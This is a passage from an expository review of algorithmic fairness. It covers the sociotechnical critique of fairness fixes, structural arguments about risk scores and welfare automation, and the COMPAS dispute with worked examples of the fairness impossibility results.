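The ripple effect trap is the failure to foresee how a new technology will change the behaviour and values of the people around it. Selbst and colleagues count at least seven recognised purposes of punishment, among them rehabilitation and retribution. A score for the risk of reoffending is mainly relevant to one of them, keeping dangerous people off the streets. Judges who see the score every day may come to give that purpose more weight. This part of the argument is a reason to look for such a shift, but not evidence that it occurs.

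Defendants can react as well. COMPAS, the risk score that ProPublica criticised, used a questionnaire that asked how many of a person's friends had been arrested. Anyone who guesses its purpose has a reason to lie, and a model built for honest answers will then produce inaccurate scores. Staff may also use a new tool to pursue existing rivalries. When CT scanners arrived in two otherwise identical hospitals, radiologists and technicians fought over who could run the machines and interpret the results. A new government can even reverse a tool's purpose, for example by using a risk score to jail more people when the previous administration adopted it to jail fewer.

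Selbst and colleagues admit that nobody can prevent every unintended consequence. They recommend pilot studies, which could show before full deployment whether judges follow the tool's recommendations, and "what if" exercises about a change in who controls the tool.

The last trap, solutionism, is failing to recognise that the best solution may not involve technology. A team that begins with a model and gradually adds more of its setting never has to ask whether it should have built the model. Selbst and colleagues would be reluctant to build one when the meaning of fairness is politically unsettled or the setting is too complex to model. Before designing a pretrial risk score, they would compare it with what judges already do and with policies that make scoring unnecessary, such as releasing people charged with nonviolent crimes by default. Designers do not always have this choice. Pennsylvania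 law, for example, requires risk assessment at sentencing.

### Organisations and the people in them

Researchers in information systems, a field that studies how organisations use computers, extended the argument to employers and their staff. In *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021) reviewed research published between 2017 and 2020 to identify its assumptions, and criticised both the technical and the social studies. Their abstract reports 310 articles, but the appendix to their manuscript counts 280, of which they classed 210 as technical and 70 as social.

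| Assumption | Kind of research | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Technical | Every bias has a technical solution |
| Equivalence | Technical | Definitions of fairness are interchangeable |
| Translation | Technical | A formula can express a moral or legal rule without loss |
| Distributiveness | Technical | All unfairness is an uneven distribution of something |
| Explicitness | Technical | Developers can list the relevant prejudices and groups in advance |
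| Independence | Technical | A fix will still work in another setting, at a later date or alongside other software |
| Black box | Social | Technical methods are all much the same |
| Bad actor | Social | Either the technology or the people are to blame |
| Purity | Social | Either human institutions or algorithms set the standard of fairness |

The distributiveness assumption is perhaps the least obvious. A face-recognition system that fails for some people of colour affects their dignity, but technical researchers are likely to treat this as an uneven share of correctly recognised faces. The independence assumption is easier to notice. Some researchers demonstrated their methods on American census data from the 1990s and recommended them for future use.

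The black box assumption also causes harm when critics hold it, because those who see no differences between technical methods may propose reforms that disable the useful ones. Dolata and colleagues mention bans on collecting sensitive attributes such as ethnicity, which many methods for correcting bias need. In a large firm, one department can impose such a ban while another buys software that depends on the data.

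The review illustrates the assumptions with quotations but does not count how many articles make each one, so it is better evidence that the assumptions exist than that they are widespread. It also found no article that treated the technical and social parts as fully interdependent. This is partly because Dolata and colleagues used a strict definition, under which they classed several self-described sociotechnical articles as social.

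Dolata and colleagues warn firms against assuming that they have dealt with bias once an employee has to sign off each decision. The employee does not judge independently of the software, which has already influenced what the employee looks at and what form the answer must take. Employees may then explain the output instead of checking it. The researchers therefore want firms to test the decisions that the person and the software produce together.

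In *Algorithmic bias: review, synthesis, and future research directions*, Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei (2021) reviewed 56 papers, leaving out the highly technical ones. Most discussed bias conceptually, and few tested how it affects behaviour. To address this gap, they adapted a psychological theory in which a stimulus changes a person's inner state, which then leads to a response. In their version, the stimulus is the bias that an analyst can measure in a system's outputs. The inner state is how fair the user thinks the system is. The response is whether the user accepts a recommendation, prefers the algorithm to a human, or adopts the system at all.

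Two of their seven propositions describe this chain. Greater bias lowers perceived fairness, and lower perceived fairness makes people less willing to accept and use the system. The other five name circumstances that strengthen or weaken the links:

- the user's own beliefs, including prejudice and trust in technology
- the task, including how much is at stake
- the technology, for instance whether it explains its outputs
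- the organisation's policies
- the law and culture outside it

Two recruiters may receive the same shortlist, skewed towards men. According to the main chain, both should think it unfair and reject it. But a recruiter who believes that men make better executives may find it fair, and may cite it to justify a choice already made. The two recruiters can therefore respond in opposite ways to the same measured bias, so an employer could not predict either response from an audit of the model.

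Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei propose this model but do not test it. Its weak point is probably the first link, because people can react to unfairness only if they perceive it. The insurer's recruiter sees one red mark at a time, and nothing on the screen shows that the tool wrongly flags far more of the stayers in one group than in the other. Bias might therefore have no effect on how fair the recruiter thinks the tool is. If so, the group totals would be worth displaying, though it is not known whether recruiters would act on them.

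A third contribution concerns managers. In *Integrating Behavioral, Economic, and Technical Insights to Understand and Address Algorithmic Bias*, Adomavicius and Yang (2022) argue that bias is "not just a technical" problem and that solving it also requires understanding behaviour and economic incentives. They list decisions that people must make about a model: what fairness objective to pursue, what trade-offs to accept, how to use the outputs and how to govern the resulting decisions. The insurer's incentives show why economics matters. Replacing a worker who leaves costs the firm money, whereas wrongly rejecting someone who would have stayed has little visible cost. A manager who responds sensibly to those costs will tolerate many false positives, whatever the engineers recommend.

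### Whether the argument shows that technical fixes fail

Selbst and colleagues' abstract describes technical interventions in society as "ineffective, inaccurate, and sometimes dangerously misguided". Elsewhere they call most individual contributions to the field excellent on their own terms, and say that fair machine learning is not impossible. These milder statements fit their argument better, because it shows that a fair model is not enough for a fair decision but leaves open how much a better model helps.

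The category claim is also too strong if taken literally. An entrance exam that only former pupils of one school could pass would be unfair in an ordinary sense before anyone took it. People who call it unfair mean that it would produce unfair results if a college used it normally. Similarly, "this model is fair" can mean that the model is fair in a particular use. Selbst and colleagues' objection then applies to vendors who don't state that use.

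The effect of a technical fix depends largely on how closely decisions follow the system's output. The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied automatically put patients who scored above the top cutoff forward for extra care, and its doctors corrected little of the bias in who enrolled. A better label would very likely have changed which patients the hospital put forward. In the benefits office, officials reversed a third of the flags in one group, so their decisions could cancel the same kind of correction before it affected anyone.

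Later writers have mostly settled on the weaker conclusion. *Fair Enough?* (2023) treats the formalism trap as a reason to use statistical measures within a wider inquiry, not as proof that they are wrong or useless. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022), a survey of criticisms, finds that technical methods can guarantee fairness only under unrealistic assumptions, but still values them as part of broader solutions. It adds that many of the difficulties are inherent in fairness itself. This is a good argument against returning to unaided human judgement, since a committee of judges would also disagree about what fairness means.

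In November 2026, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* called algorithmic fairness necessary but not sufficient for just AI, and asked developers to document why they chose their fairness measures. The paper is right that fairness is not sufficient, but it may not be necessary either if it means equal numbers in the model's output, because officials can sometimes compensate for an unequal model. Relying on them to do so would still be unwise when nobody has checked whether their changes reduce or increase the inequality.

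Looking at the whole decision process can improve technical work as well as limit its claims. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) takes this wider view to question research that treats fairness and accuracy as inherently competing goals. At the insurer, a fairness constraint seemed to cause six extra mistakes among 300 people. But the engineers counted a mistake whenever the model's output differed from the file, and the file listed people whom a hostile supervisor had driven out as ordinary leavers. Some of the extra mistakes might only be mismatches with bad records.

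### How far the context extends

The advice to consider the context sets no limit on how much context to include. A recruiter's decisions depend on a manager's targets, which depend on the firm's finances, the local labour market and the schools. An engineer who must model all of it will never finish, and a firm that wants to avoid an unfavourable measurement can always say that the measurement lacks context. The whole decision process is also harder to test than a model alone, because an investigator cannot rerun a recruiter's decision as Kleinberg and colleagues would rerun a model's.

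Selbst and colleagues accept part of this objection. They call designing for every social circumstance an impossible task, and agree that including everything would destroy the benefits of abstraction. Their answer is that designers should follow a process instead of searching for a finished solution. The process takes the five traps in reverse order:

1. Is a technical solution appropriate here at all?
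2. Will introducing it change the setting so much that it no longer solves the original problem?
3. Can it accommodate procedure, context and disagreement about fairness?
4. Does it fit the particular place where people will use it?
5. Does the analysis include the people who affect the outcome, as well as the data?

Designers may stop at any step and consider building a technical solution, but only if they examine all the traps and publish the results as limitations of the work. Researchers who cannot work with experts on the setting should at least state clearly what their results do not cover.

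This sets a minimum and a duty of disclosure, but it is not a stopping rule like the one Hays and colleagues offered for retraining, where a firm stops once the expected gain from another model falls below its cost. Nobody can calculate the expected gain from interviewing one more manager. Separating measurement from explanation provides a partial rule. To measure the disparity in the benefits office, an analyst has to follow each case only until the investigation begins or the flag lapses. Adding the managers' targets would not change the totals of 22 and 34, but it might explain them. Anyone who wanted to reduce the gap would have to keep looking until they found something the office could change.

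Some researchers have begun to turn the general advice into working methods. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) describes a method in which people involved in hiring help map how information passes between them and the software. The map shows which general concerns matter in that process and which cannot arise because of how it is organised. On the insurer's map, the score of 0.46 would stay in the software and only "high risk" would reach the recruiter, which is an obvious place to intervene. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) traces problems through a system's life, since an omission in the original requirements can become a flaw in the design or a gap in the testing. It recommends that organisations keep a continuous record of such problems instead of correcting them afterwards. Both methods help people find places where bias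 could enter, but an organisation would still have to count its decisions to learn whether they become fairer.

The division Dolata and colleagues described has lasted. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026) compared work in software engineering and the human sciences, and found 20 human sciences articles that criticised AI practitioners for failing to deal with the complexity of social life. Seven articles argued for refusing certain technologies, including surveillance systems, on the ground that no design can make them fair.

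## The view that the causes lie in society and some systems should not be built

Arguments against building a system usually start with the society that produced its records. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin, commenting in Science on the health-risk study by Obermeyer and colleagues, objected to the idea that Black patients simply cost less, arguing that the health system values them less. A better label would get more Black patients onto the care programme but would not change how hospitals had treated them in the years the bills cover.

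Benjamin's *Race After Technology* (2019) calls this pattern "the New Jim Code", after the Jim Crow laws that segregated the American South. The term covers technologies that reproduce old inequalities while seeming more objective than what came before. Some examples are older than computers. *Bias does not equal bias* mentions Benjamin's discussion of the photography industry, whose standard chemistry suited light faces and made dark ones look undifferentiated. Decades later, the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini showed that a widely used face-detection program did not detect her face until she put on a white mask.

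### Looking for the faulty part

Engineers who find bias usually trace it to something specific, such as a skewed dataset. *Where fairness fails* (Hoffmann, 2019) compares this habit to a weakness in American discrimination law. The legal scholar Alan Freeman argued in 1978 that the Supreme Court had come to require victims to identify a culprit and trace a particular harm to that culprit's conduct, which excluded conditions that no single person had caused. Researchers who look for "bad data" instead of "bad actors" overlook the same conditions. If the insurer's vendor removed Nadia's distance from work as an input to the model, the segregated districts that made it a proxy would remain and would still affect schools and job histories.

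Courts also considered one kind of disadvantage at a time. In cases that the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw studied, Black women lost employment claims partly because judges compared them with Black men on race and with White women on sex. An employer that hired plenty of Black men and White women but no Black women could pass both comparisons. Computer scientists can now test a model on a huge number of combined groups. Hoffmann calls this an improvement but objects that it takes the groups as given, whereas Crenshaw asked how institutions come to rank people this way. Equal error rates can also hide unequal harm. Even if the insurer wrongly flagged the same share of both groups, a well-off applicant would have more time and money to contest the result.

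Hoffmann adds that researchers mostly look at how rights, opportunities and money are distributed. Search results that degrade people, like those Noble found, injure their dignity, which a company cannot restore by redistributing anything.

This argument is conceptual and gives engineers little to act on. The legal demand for a specific cause has faults, but it helps a court decide who should be ordered to change what. Hoffmann accepts that the problem has no easy fix in code and offers the critique as a starting point for research.

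### Automated welfare

*Automating Inequality* (Eubanks, 2018) describes a woman in Indiana who lost her benefits while she was dying, and a family in Pennsylvania who lived in fear of losing their daughter because they fitted a statistical profile. Eubanks places such automated systems in a tradition of punitive poverty relief that goes back to the 1820s, and calls them a "digital poorhouse". Like the old poorhouses, they discourage people from claiming help and sort the deserving from the undeserving. They also hide poverty from the middle class, which makes harsh decisions easier to accept.

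If Eubanks is right, the Pennsylvania family would still be afraid even if the model judged Black and White families with equal accuracy. The stories cannot show how common such harm is, or whether caseworkers applying the same rules by hand would have been kinder. The history suggests they might not have been, since poorhouses treated people harshly without computers. According to a passage that Hoffmann quotes, software adds speed and scale.

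An audit for discrimination could miss this harm, because poverty is seldom a protected attribute. Philipp Hacker and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius have examined whether European Union law should make it one, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Hacker & Borgesius on Automated Poverty* (2026). They point out that a state may use software to look for welfare fraud while giving less attention to wealthy people who avoid tax.

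### When the data are right

In *Bias does not equal bias*, Paola Lopez sorts biases by whether the data misdescribe the world and whether an inequality in society explains the bias. She counts an inequality only if it follows an attribute that the country's discrimination law protects, so she too leaves out poverty.

| Type of bias | Do the data misdescribe the world? | Does inequality explain the bias? | Example |
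|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Yes | No | A job forecast trained on records from before the pandemic |
| Socio-technical | Yes | Yes | Cost of care standing in for need of care |
| Societal | No | Yes | Women's lower predicted chances of finding work in Austria |

Engineers can in theory repair technical and socio-technical bias with better data, a better label or a better model, but they may have reasons not to. Contractors collecting images of faces to make Google's face recognition work better on dark skin were accused of targeting homeless Black people. Some people also do not want cameras to recognise them.

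Societal bias is different because the data contain no error to repair. The Austrian employment service's model used records from 2015 onwards to estimate, among other things, who would find at least three months' work within seven months. Besides "female", the entries that lowered the estimate included being over 50, having a disability, having childcare responsibilities and being a citizen of a non-EU country. Someone with only one of these entries could still be placed in the middle group, which had full access to support, but several could put a person in the lowest group, which the service planned to hand over to outside agencies. Deleting the entries would make the forecast less accurate, and Lopez argues that any accurate forecast built for this purpose would contain similar biases.

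Lopez therefore wants political action to change how the service uses the forecast, and possibly a ban if the service will not change this. The same model could instead be used as evidence of discrimination in the labour market, or to direct help first to the people with the worst chances.

The service defended its plan as efficient. Spending on the middle group might get more people into work, but the forecast could not show this because it estimated who would find a job, not how much support would improve someone's chances. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, gives the example of two students equally likely to drop out of college, one because the work is too hard and the other to found a technology company. Counselling would do far more for the struggling student. Without an estimate of how much support would help, neither the service nor its critics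 could tell where the money would do most good.

The categories also overlap, as Lopez admits. Criminal records are the hardest case because uneven policing distorts them, but they also reflect real differences that poverty and discrimination have produced. Often nobody knows how much each contributes to the records.

### Why detain on a score?

Since ProPublica's report, most of the debate about American pretrial risk scores has been over whether they are fair, and by which measure. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) calls this approach formal algorithmic fairness. It follows the principle of treating like cases alike, and considers only the moment of decision. Substantive algorithmic fairness also considers the inequality behind the data and what happens to people after the decision.

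A score that never makes a mistake shows the difference most clearly. In an invented example, a court hears 1,000 defendants from each of two groups. If released, 300 people in the first group and 200 in the second would commit an offence before trial, and the score flags exactly those people. Its false positive rate is zero and its precision is 100% in both groups, so it passes every fairness test that compares errors. Judges who detain everyone it flags would jail 30% of the first group and 20% of the second.

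Green accepts that Black defendants in the United States reoffend at higher average rates, and attributes this to past and present discrimination, which has put more Black people in conditions that lead to crime. A perfectly accurate risk score would spare low-risk Black defendants whom a judge might have stereotyped, but it would also jail many others for a risk that an unjust society had helped to create. People who care only about the moment of decision would consider the score fair and see nothing left to correct.

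Green proposes two responses. The "relational response" reduces the inequality that feeds into the decision, for example through schooling, welfare and housing, all of which can lower crime. The "structural response" reduces the harm a high score does to the person who gets it. The table shows the effect of each in the invented court, where the score is still perfect. Its figures are based on the assumptions that the relational response cuts offending in the first group from 30% to 24%, and that only one flagged defendant in ten would commit a serious violent offence.

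| Policy | Jailed, first group | Jailed, second group | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detain everyone flagged | 300 | 200 | 100 | 1.5 |
| Reduce offending in the first group, then detain everyone flagged | 240 | 200 | 40 | 1.2 |
| Detain only those who would commit a serious violent offence | 30 | 20 | 10 | 1.5 |

The last policy jails 450 fewer people than the first, yet an audit that reported only the ratio between the groups would find no improvement. (The court would also have to accept 450 lesser offences, or find some other way to prevent them.)

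This changes the question from which score to use to why a court should detain anyone on the basis of a score. Green cites research in which pretrial detention made conviction more likely and later employment less likely. Detention prevented some crime while people were in jail but led to more afterwards, so it had no net effect on crime. In a study that Narayanan describes, Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson tried to weigh the harm of jail directly against the harm of crime by asking survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. People dreaded jail so much that detention would be justified only for defendants with an extremely high risk of serious crime, and no existing tool could identify them. Answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence, but most studies comparing judges with algorithms had left out the harm of detention.

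One can also object to COMPAS for reasons other than race. Narayanan asks whether it would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity, and notes a long debate about whether a state may lock people up for what they might do.

Green asks whether an algorithm could help only after diagnosing the inequality and choosing a reform. Sometimes an algorithm can help. For example, several American states use software to clear criminal records faster, and a risk score could be used to direct defendants towards support. Green accepts the ordinary fairness measures where neither the data nor the decision involves a social hierarchy.

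### The judge who remains

A court that drops its risk score but keeps detaining people still relies on judges to guess who is dangerous. *Bias In, Bias Out* (Mayson, 2019) compares all prediction to a mirror of the past, with a judge's reflection of anecdotes cloudier than an algorithm's precise reflection of digital records. Rejecting the algorithm leaves the racial inequality in place and makes it harder to see. It may also give up a chance to reduce crime. In the bail simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, better predictions could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people.

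Green answers that courts have options other than a biased algorithm or a biased judge. Several jurisdictions have stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies, and observed no increase in reoffending. This is a good answer for minor charges, but it does not help with a defendant accused of a serious assault, whom a judge must assess with or without a score.

Mayson expects human predictions to be as unequal as algorithmic ones but does not show that this is true of any particular court. The two scholars agree more than their starting points suggest. Mayson also wants courts to respond to risk with support wherever possible. She thinks that if arrest records cannot measure the risk of serious crime without racial distortion, they cannot justify detention, whether a person or an algorithm makes the prediction.

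### Decisions that cannot wait

One argument for small technical fixes is that courts and hospitals make decisions every day, while housing and schools take decades to change. A common reply is that these fixes delay the larger reform. Green (2020) warned in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* that "fair" algorithms can reinforce discrimination. In a later article, Green adds that risk scores make detention look like the proper response to risk.

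Narayanan similarly argues that hiring software lets employers avoid admitting that they do not know how to pick good workers, and that auditing it for bias is "a bandage for a bandage". One video-interview product, Retorio, gave the same recording a much higher score after someone digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A product like that could treat every race and sex equally and still make call-centre applicants record interviews for software that cannot assess whether they suit the job. Vendors have gained good publicity from bias audits but, as far as Narayanan knows, have never let outsiders test whether their products predict job performance.

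Narayanan concedes that the claim that fixes delay reform is hard to test. Until someone tests it, it is a weak reason to withhold a correction that would help people now. For example, the sicker Black patients just below the health-risk cutoff had little to gain from waiting for a fairer health system.

Green thinks reformers can start now. They can list the changes they want, keep those that would probably work, and begin with whatever has enough political support, since each change is useful on its own. This answers the charge of utopianism, but it also leaves room for many of the modest fixes that other critics distrust. Reformers may also fail to win political support. Narayanan thinks the public should decide how much disparity is acceptable, and observes that redistribution remains unpopular in the United States.

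### Which systems to refuse

A policy of refusal needs some way to tell which systems to refuse. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, propose one for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then decide about that person on the strength of the prediction. They found 47 applications in 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight closely. They identify seven flaws:

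- A correct prediction can lead to a bad decision. Setting high bail for a risky defendant can itself make reoffending more likely.
- The label differs from what the organisation cares about.
- The training data come from somewhere else. In some places that use one pretrial tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the tool's training data, so its cutoffs lead to too much detention.
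- Social outcomes are hard to predict by any method.
- Equalising a statistic between groups can leave the underlying inequality as it was.
- Proper appeals need staff, which uses up the savings from automation. Without them, people cannot correct false accusations, as in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.
- People adapt to the score. A proposed formula for allocating kidneys would have given some patients a reason to neglect their own.

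Wang and colleagues would treat any such system as illegitimate until its developer explains how it avoids these flaws. In the 2024 journal version, they argue that the flaws undermine the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers themselves promise. This argument is strong because people can accept it without sharing the critics' politics.

Too many systems probably fail the test. One of the eight is the health-risk score, which is used to allocate extra care rather than jail, and whose maker found that a new label removed most of the measured bias. Human decisions also share several of the flaws, since a judge cannot foresee the future either. The proposal is sensible as a rule about who has to produce evidence, but it cannot show whether a system is worse than what it would replace.

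Green's own test is whether the data reflect a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes it worse. People disagree about the answers, and supporters of pretrial scores tend to answer no to both questions. Green wants disadvantaged communities to have a strong voice in answering them, which is more a proposal about who should decide than a criterion for deciding.

Most of the systems that organisations have given up failed on narrower grounds. Oregon dropped a tool for choosing which families to investigate in 2022, after criticism of racial bias in a similar tool in Pennsylvania. Amsterdam abandoned its welfare-fraud model after measurements again showed bias. The software company Epic stopped selling a one-size-fits-all sepsis predictor that had proved much less accurate than advertised. Austria's data protection authority banned the employment service's system in August 2020 because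 it lacked a basis in legislation, safeguards against caseworkers simply accepting its output, and an impact assessment. The service won an appeal that December, and the dispute went to a higher court.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to the structural argument. Since February 2025 it has banned using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits. The ban applies no matter how accurate the predictions are or how evenly their errors are spread across groups. But its stated basis is the presumption of innocence, and it does not cover tools that also use verifiable facts linked to a crime, so a risk score that draws on past convictions may still be lawful.

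## Can mathematics settle what counts as fair?

The 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, was about precision and the false positive rate, the same two measures over which the insurer's vendor and a rejected applicant disagreed. The dispute led researchers to prove that a tool can rarely satisfy both sides.

### The COMPAS dispute

The news organisation ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores from Broward County under Florida's open-records law. The county mainly used the scores to decide whom to release before trial. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the vendor, Northpointe, labels 1 to 4 "low". ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how its reporters matched people scored in 2013 and 2014 with court and jail records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and any score above 4 as a prediction of it.

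| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Scored above 4, and reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Scored above 4, but did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Scored low, but reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Scored low, and did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool failed to flag. ProPublica called COMPAS biased because both kinds of error disadvantaged Black defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their White counterparts to score above 4, and White defendants who did reoffend were more likely than their Black counterparts to have a low score.

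Northpointe answered that a score is fair if it means the same thing whoever receives it. By that standard COMPAS did well, since its precision was similar for both races. Other critics of ProPublica pointed out that Black and White defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate, a property called calibration. Both sides had calculated correctly, but ProPublica measured how often the tool had rated people who did not reoffend as high risk, while Northpointe measured how many people with high scores reoffended.

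They also argued about method. Some critics thought a cutoff of 4 was too low, but when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica accepted that 4 of the 10,985 records in one analysis were faulty but said removing them would not change the result. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found an important mistake in how ProPublica built its two-year datasets, so the exact percentages need some caution. But better data could not have settled which measure of fairness to use.

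### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the disputed measures are tied together by an identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate and FNR is the false negative rate, so 1 − FNR is the detection rate, the share of people with the outcome whom the tool flags. PPV is the positive predictive value, also called precision. The base rate, p, is the share of the group that has the outcome.

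The identity follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the tool correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. At a precision (PPV) of 0.8, for example, there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate.

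Suppose a tool has a precision of 0.8 and a detection rate of 0.8 in two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Higher-rate group | Lower-rate group |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged (80% of them) | 400 | 160 |
| All flagged, at a precision of 0.8 | 500 | 200 |
| False positives | 100 | 40 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

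The tool is equally precise and thorough in both groups, but a person without the outcome is four times as likely to be flagged if they belong to the higher-rate group. The whole difference comes from p/(1 − p), which is 1 in the higher-rate group and 0.25 in the lower-rate group.

Making the false positive rates equal makes another measure unequal. If the tool kept its precision in the higher-rate group and cut the false positive rate there to 5%, its detection rate would drop from 80% to 20%. Similarly, Chouldechova calculated that matching White defendants' false positive rate in Broward County, at their level of precision, would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. She thought it better, at least in some cases, to let precision differ, for example by using a different cutoff for each group.

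In Broward County, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the White defendants reoffended, so some gap in error rates was unavoidable if precision was to stay equal. But the identity did not require false positive rates as far apart as 45% for Black defendants and 23% for White defendants. COMPAS detected 72% of Black reoffenders and 52% of White reoffenders. If it had detected 52% of each group with the same precision, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been 33%.

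Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for scores that are probabilities, like Nadia's 0.46. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** in each group, 46% of the people who score 0.46 have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
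- **Balance for the positive class:** people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or if it predicts perfectly. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p. If people without the outcome average x and people with it average y, then p = py + (1 − p)x, so x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p). For base rates of 50% and 20%, x = 1 − y in the first group and x = 0.25 × (1 − y) in the second. Both groups can have the same x and y only if x is 0 and y is 1, which is perfect prediction.

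When base rates are equal, the three conditions can all be met, but they aren't met automatically. Giving everyone the same score would meet them but wouldn't help anyone make a decision. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so a panel of judges writing down probabilities would face the same conflict.

### What the proofs leave open

The proofs show that certain statistics cannot all be equal at once. Researchers often call this the "impossibility of fairness", which overstates the results. Fairness would be impossible only if it required all of these statistics to be equal, and no theorem shows that it does. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend any measure, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

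Choosing a measure therefore takes reasons from outside mathematics, as Selbst and colleagues argued in describing the formalism trap. Most of these reasons concern what happens to people after they are flagged. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, because a missed patient doesn't get one. It favours equal false positive rates for detention, because a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. A doctor who applies one cutoff to every patient needs a calibrated score. These suggestions are sensible, but someone who cares more about the victims of crime could reject the one about detention without making a mathematical mistake.

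Measuring remains useful, partly because a better tool makes the conflict smaller. If precision and detection in the worked example both rose from 80% to 95%, the false positive rates would fall to 5% and 1.25%. The ratio would still be four to one, but the gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to 3.75.

The base rates used in the identity may also be wrong. Chouldechova notes that American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people recorded as not reoffending probably did. If police catch offenders from one group more often, every row of the COMPAS table is distorted, and the identity still holds exactly for the distorted numbers.

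### Settling for small gaps

The proofs concern exact equality, which few organisations demand. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) found in *The Possibility of Fairness* that if an organisation tolerates small differences, many models can come close to equality in false positive rate, false negative rate and precision at once, even when base rates differ moderately. Experiments on five real datasets supported this. A limit on places, such as a fixed number of loans or interviews, could make near-equality even easier to achieve.

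Allowing small differences in precision and detection between two groups can remove most of the gap in their false positive rates if their base rates are close. With base rates of 50% and 40%, and precision and detection both at 80%, the false positive rates are 20% and 13.3%, a gap of nearly 7 points. If precision is instead 82% in the higher-rate group and 78% in the lower-rate group, and detection is 78% and 82% respectively, the false positive rates become 17.1% and 15.4%, a gap of less than 2 points. With base rates of 50% and 20%, the same adjustment still leaves a gap of 11 points.

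This doesn't contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, who proved that a score can come close to meeting all their conditions only if it is close to one of the two exceptions. Base rates of 50% and 40% are fairly close to equal, which is one of those exceptions. Bell and colleagues' result helps organisations in that position, and they can check whether they are in it before training a model, because the calculation needs only the base rates and the gaps they will tolerate. But someone still has to decide which gaps are tolerable, and people disadvantaged by a 5-point gap may not consider it small.

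### The case against equal error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, reject the idea that error rates ought to be equal across groups. They recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, using protected attributes where these help, and then applying one cutoff to everybody. For example, women are less likely to commit a violent crime than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. Wisconsin therefore uses separate tools for women and men.

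A hypothetical example shows why a single cutoff produces unequal error rates. In it, a court hears 200 defendants from each of two districts, knows each defendant's true risk, and detains those whose risk is above 50%.

| | Riverside | Hillside |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with a 60% risk (detained) | 100 | 50 |
| Defendants with a 20% risk (released) | 100 | 150 |
| Detained who would not have offended | 40 | 20 |
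| All who would not have offended | 120 | 140 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 14% |

The court has treated people with the same risk identically, and the false positive rates differ only because more Riverside defendants are above the cutoff. To bring Riverside's rate down to 14%, the court would have to release 57 of Riverside's 100 higher-risk defendants while detaining all 50 equally risky defendants from Hillside. It could instead raise Hillside's rate by detaining Hillside defendants with a 20% risk, but this would help nobody in Riverside. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* took the second approach in a simulation, lowering the cutoff for the group with the lower false positive rate until that rate reached 26.9%.

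This is a strong argument against treating equal error rates as a goal in themselves. But it depends on the court knowing the true risks, and Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a model trained on arrests may not estimate them accurately. They suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less distorted than arrests for minor offences. They also show that calibration can conceal discrimination. A bank could refuse creditworthy people from minorities by scoring applicants only on neighbourhood and ignoring their incomes and credit histories, and its scores could still be perfectly calibrated. Unequal error rates could prompt someone to look for a problem like that, even if equalising them is the wrong way to fix it.

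The gap also does harm when nobody has done anything wrong. Chouldechova considered a policy that adds a fixed term to the sentence of everyone with a high score. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average sentences is that term multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the added term were one year, then on ProPublica's figures Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months longer on average than White defendants who would not reoffend.

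### Changing what a flag leads to

Green thinks both sides of the COMPAS dispute took too much for granted. He argues that the dilemma arises when an oppressed group has a higher base rate and the authorities punish people for it. His relational and structural responses are meant to change both of these conditions.

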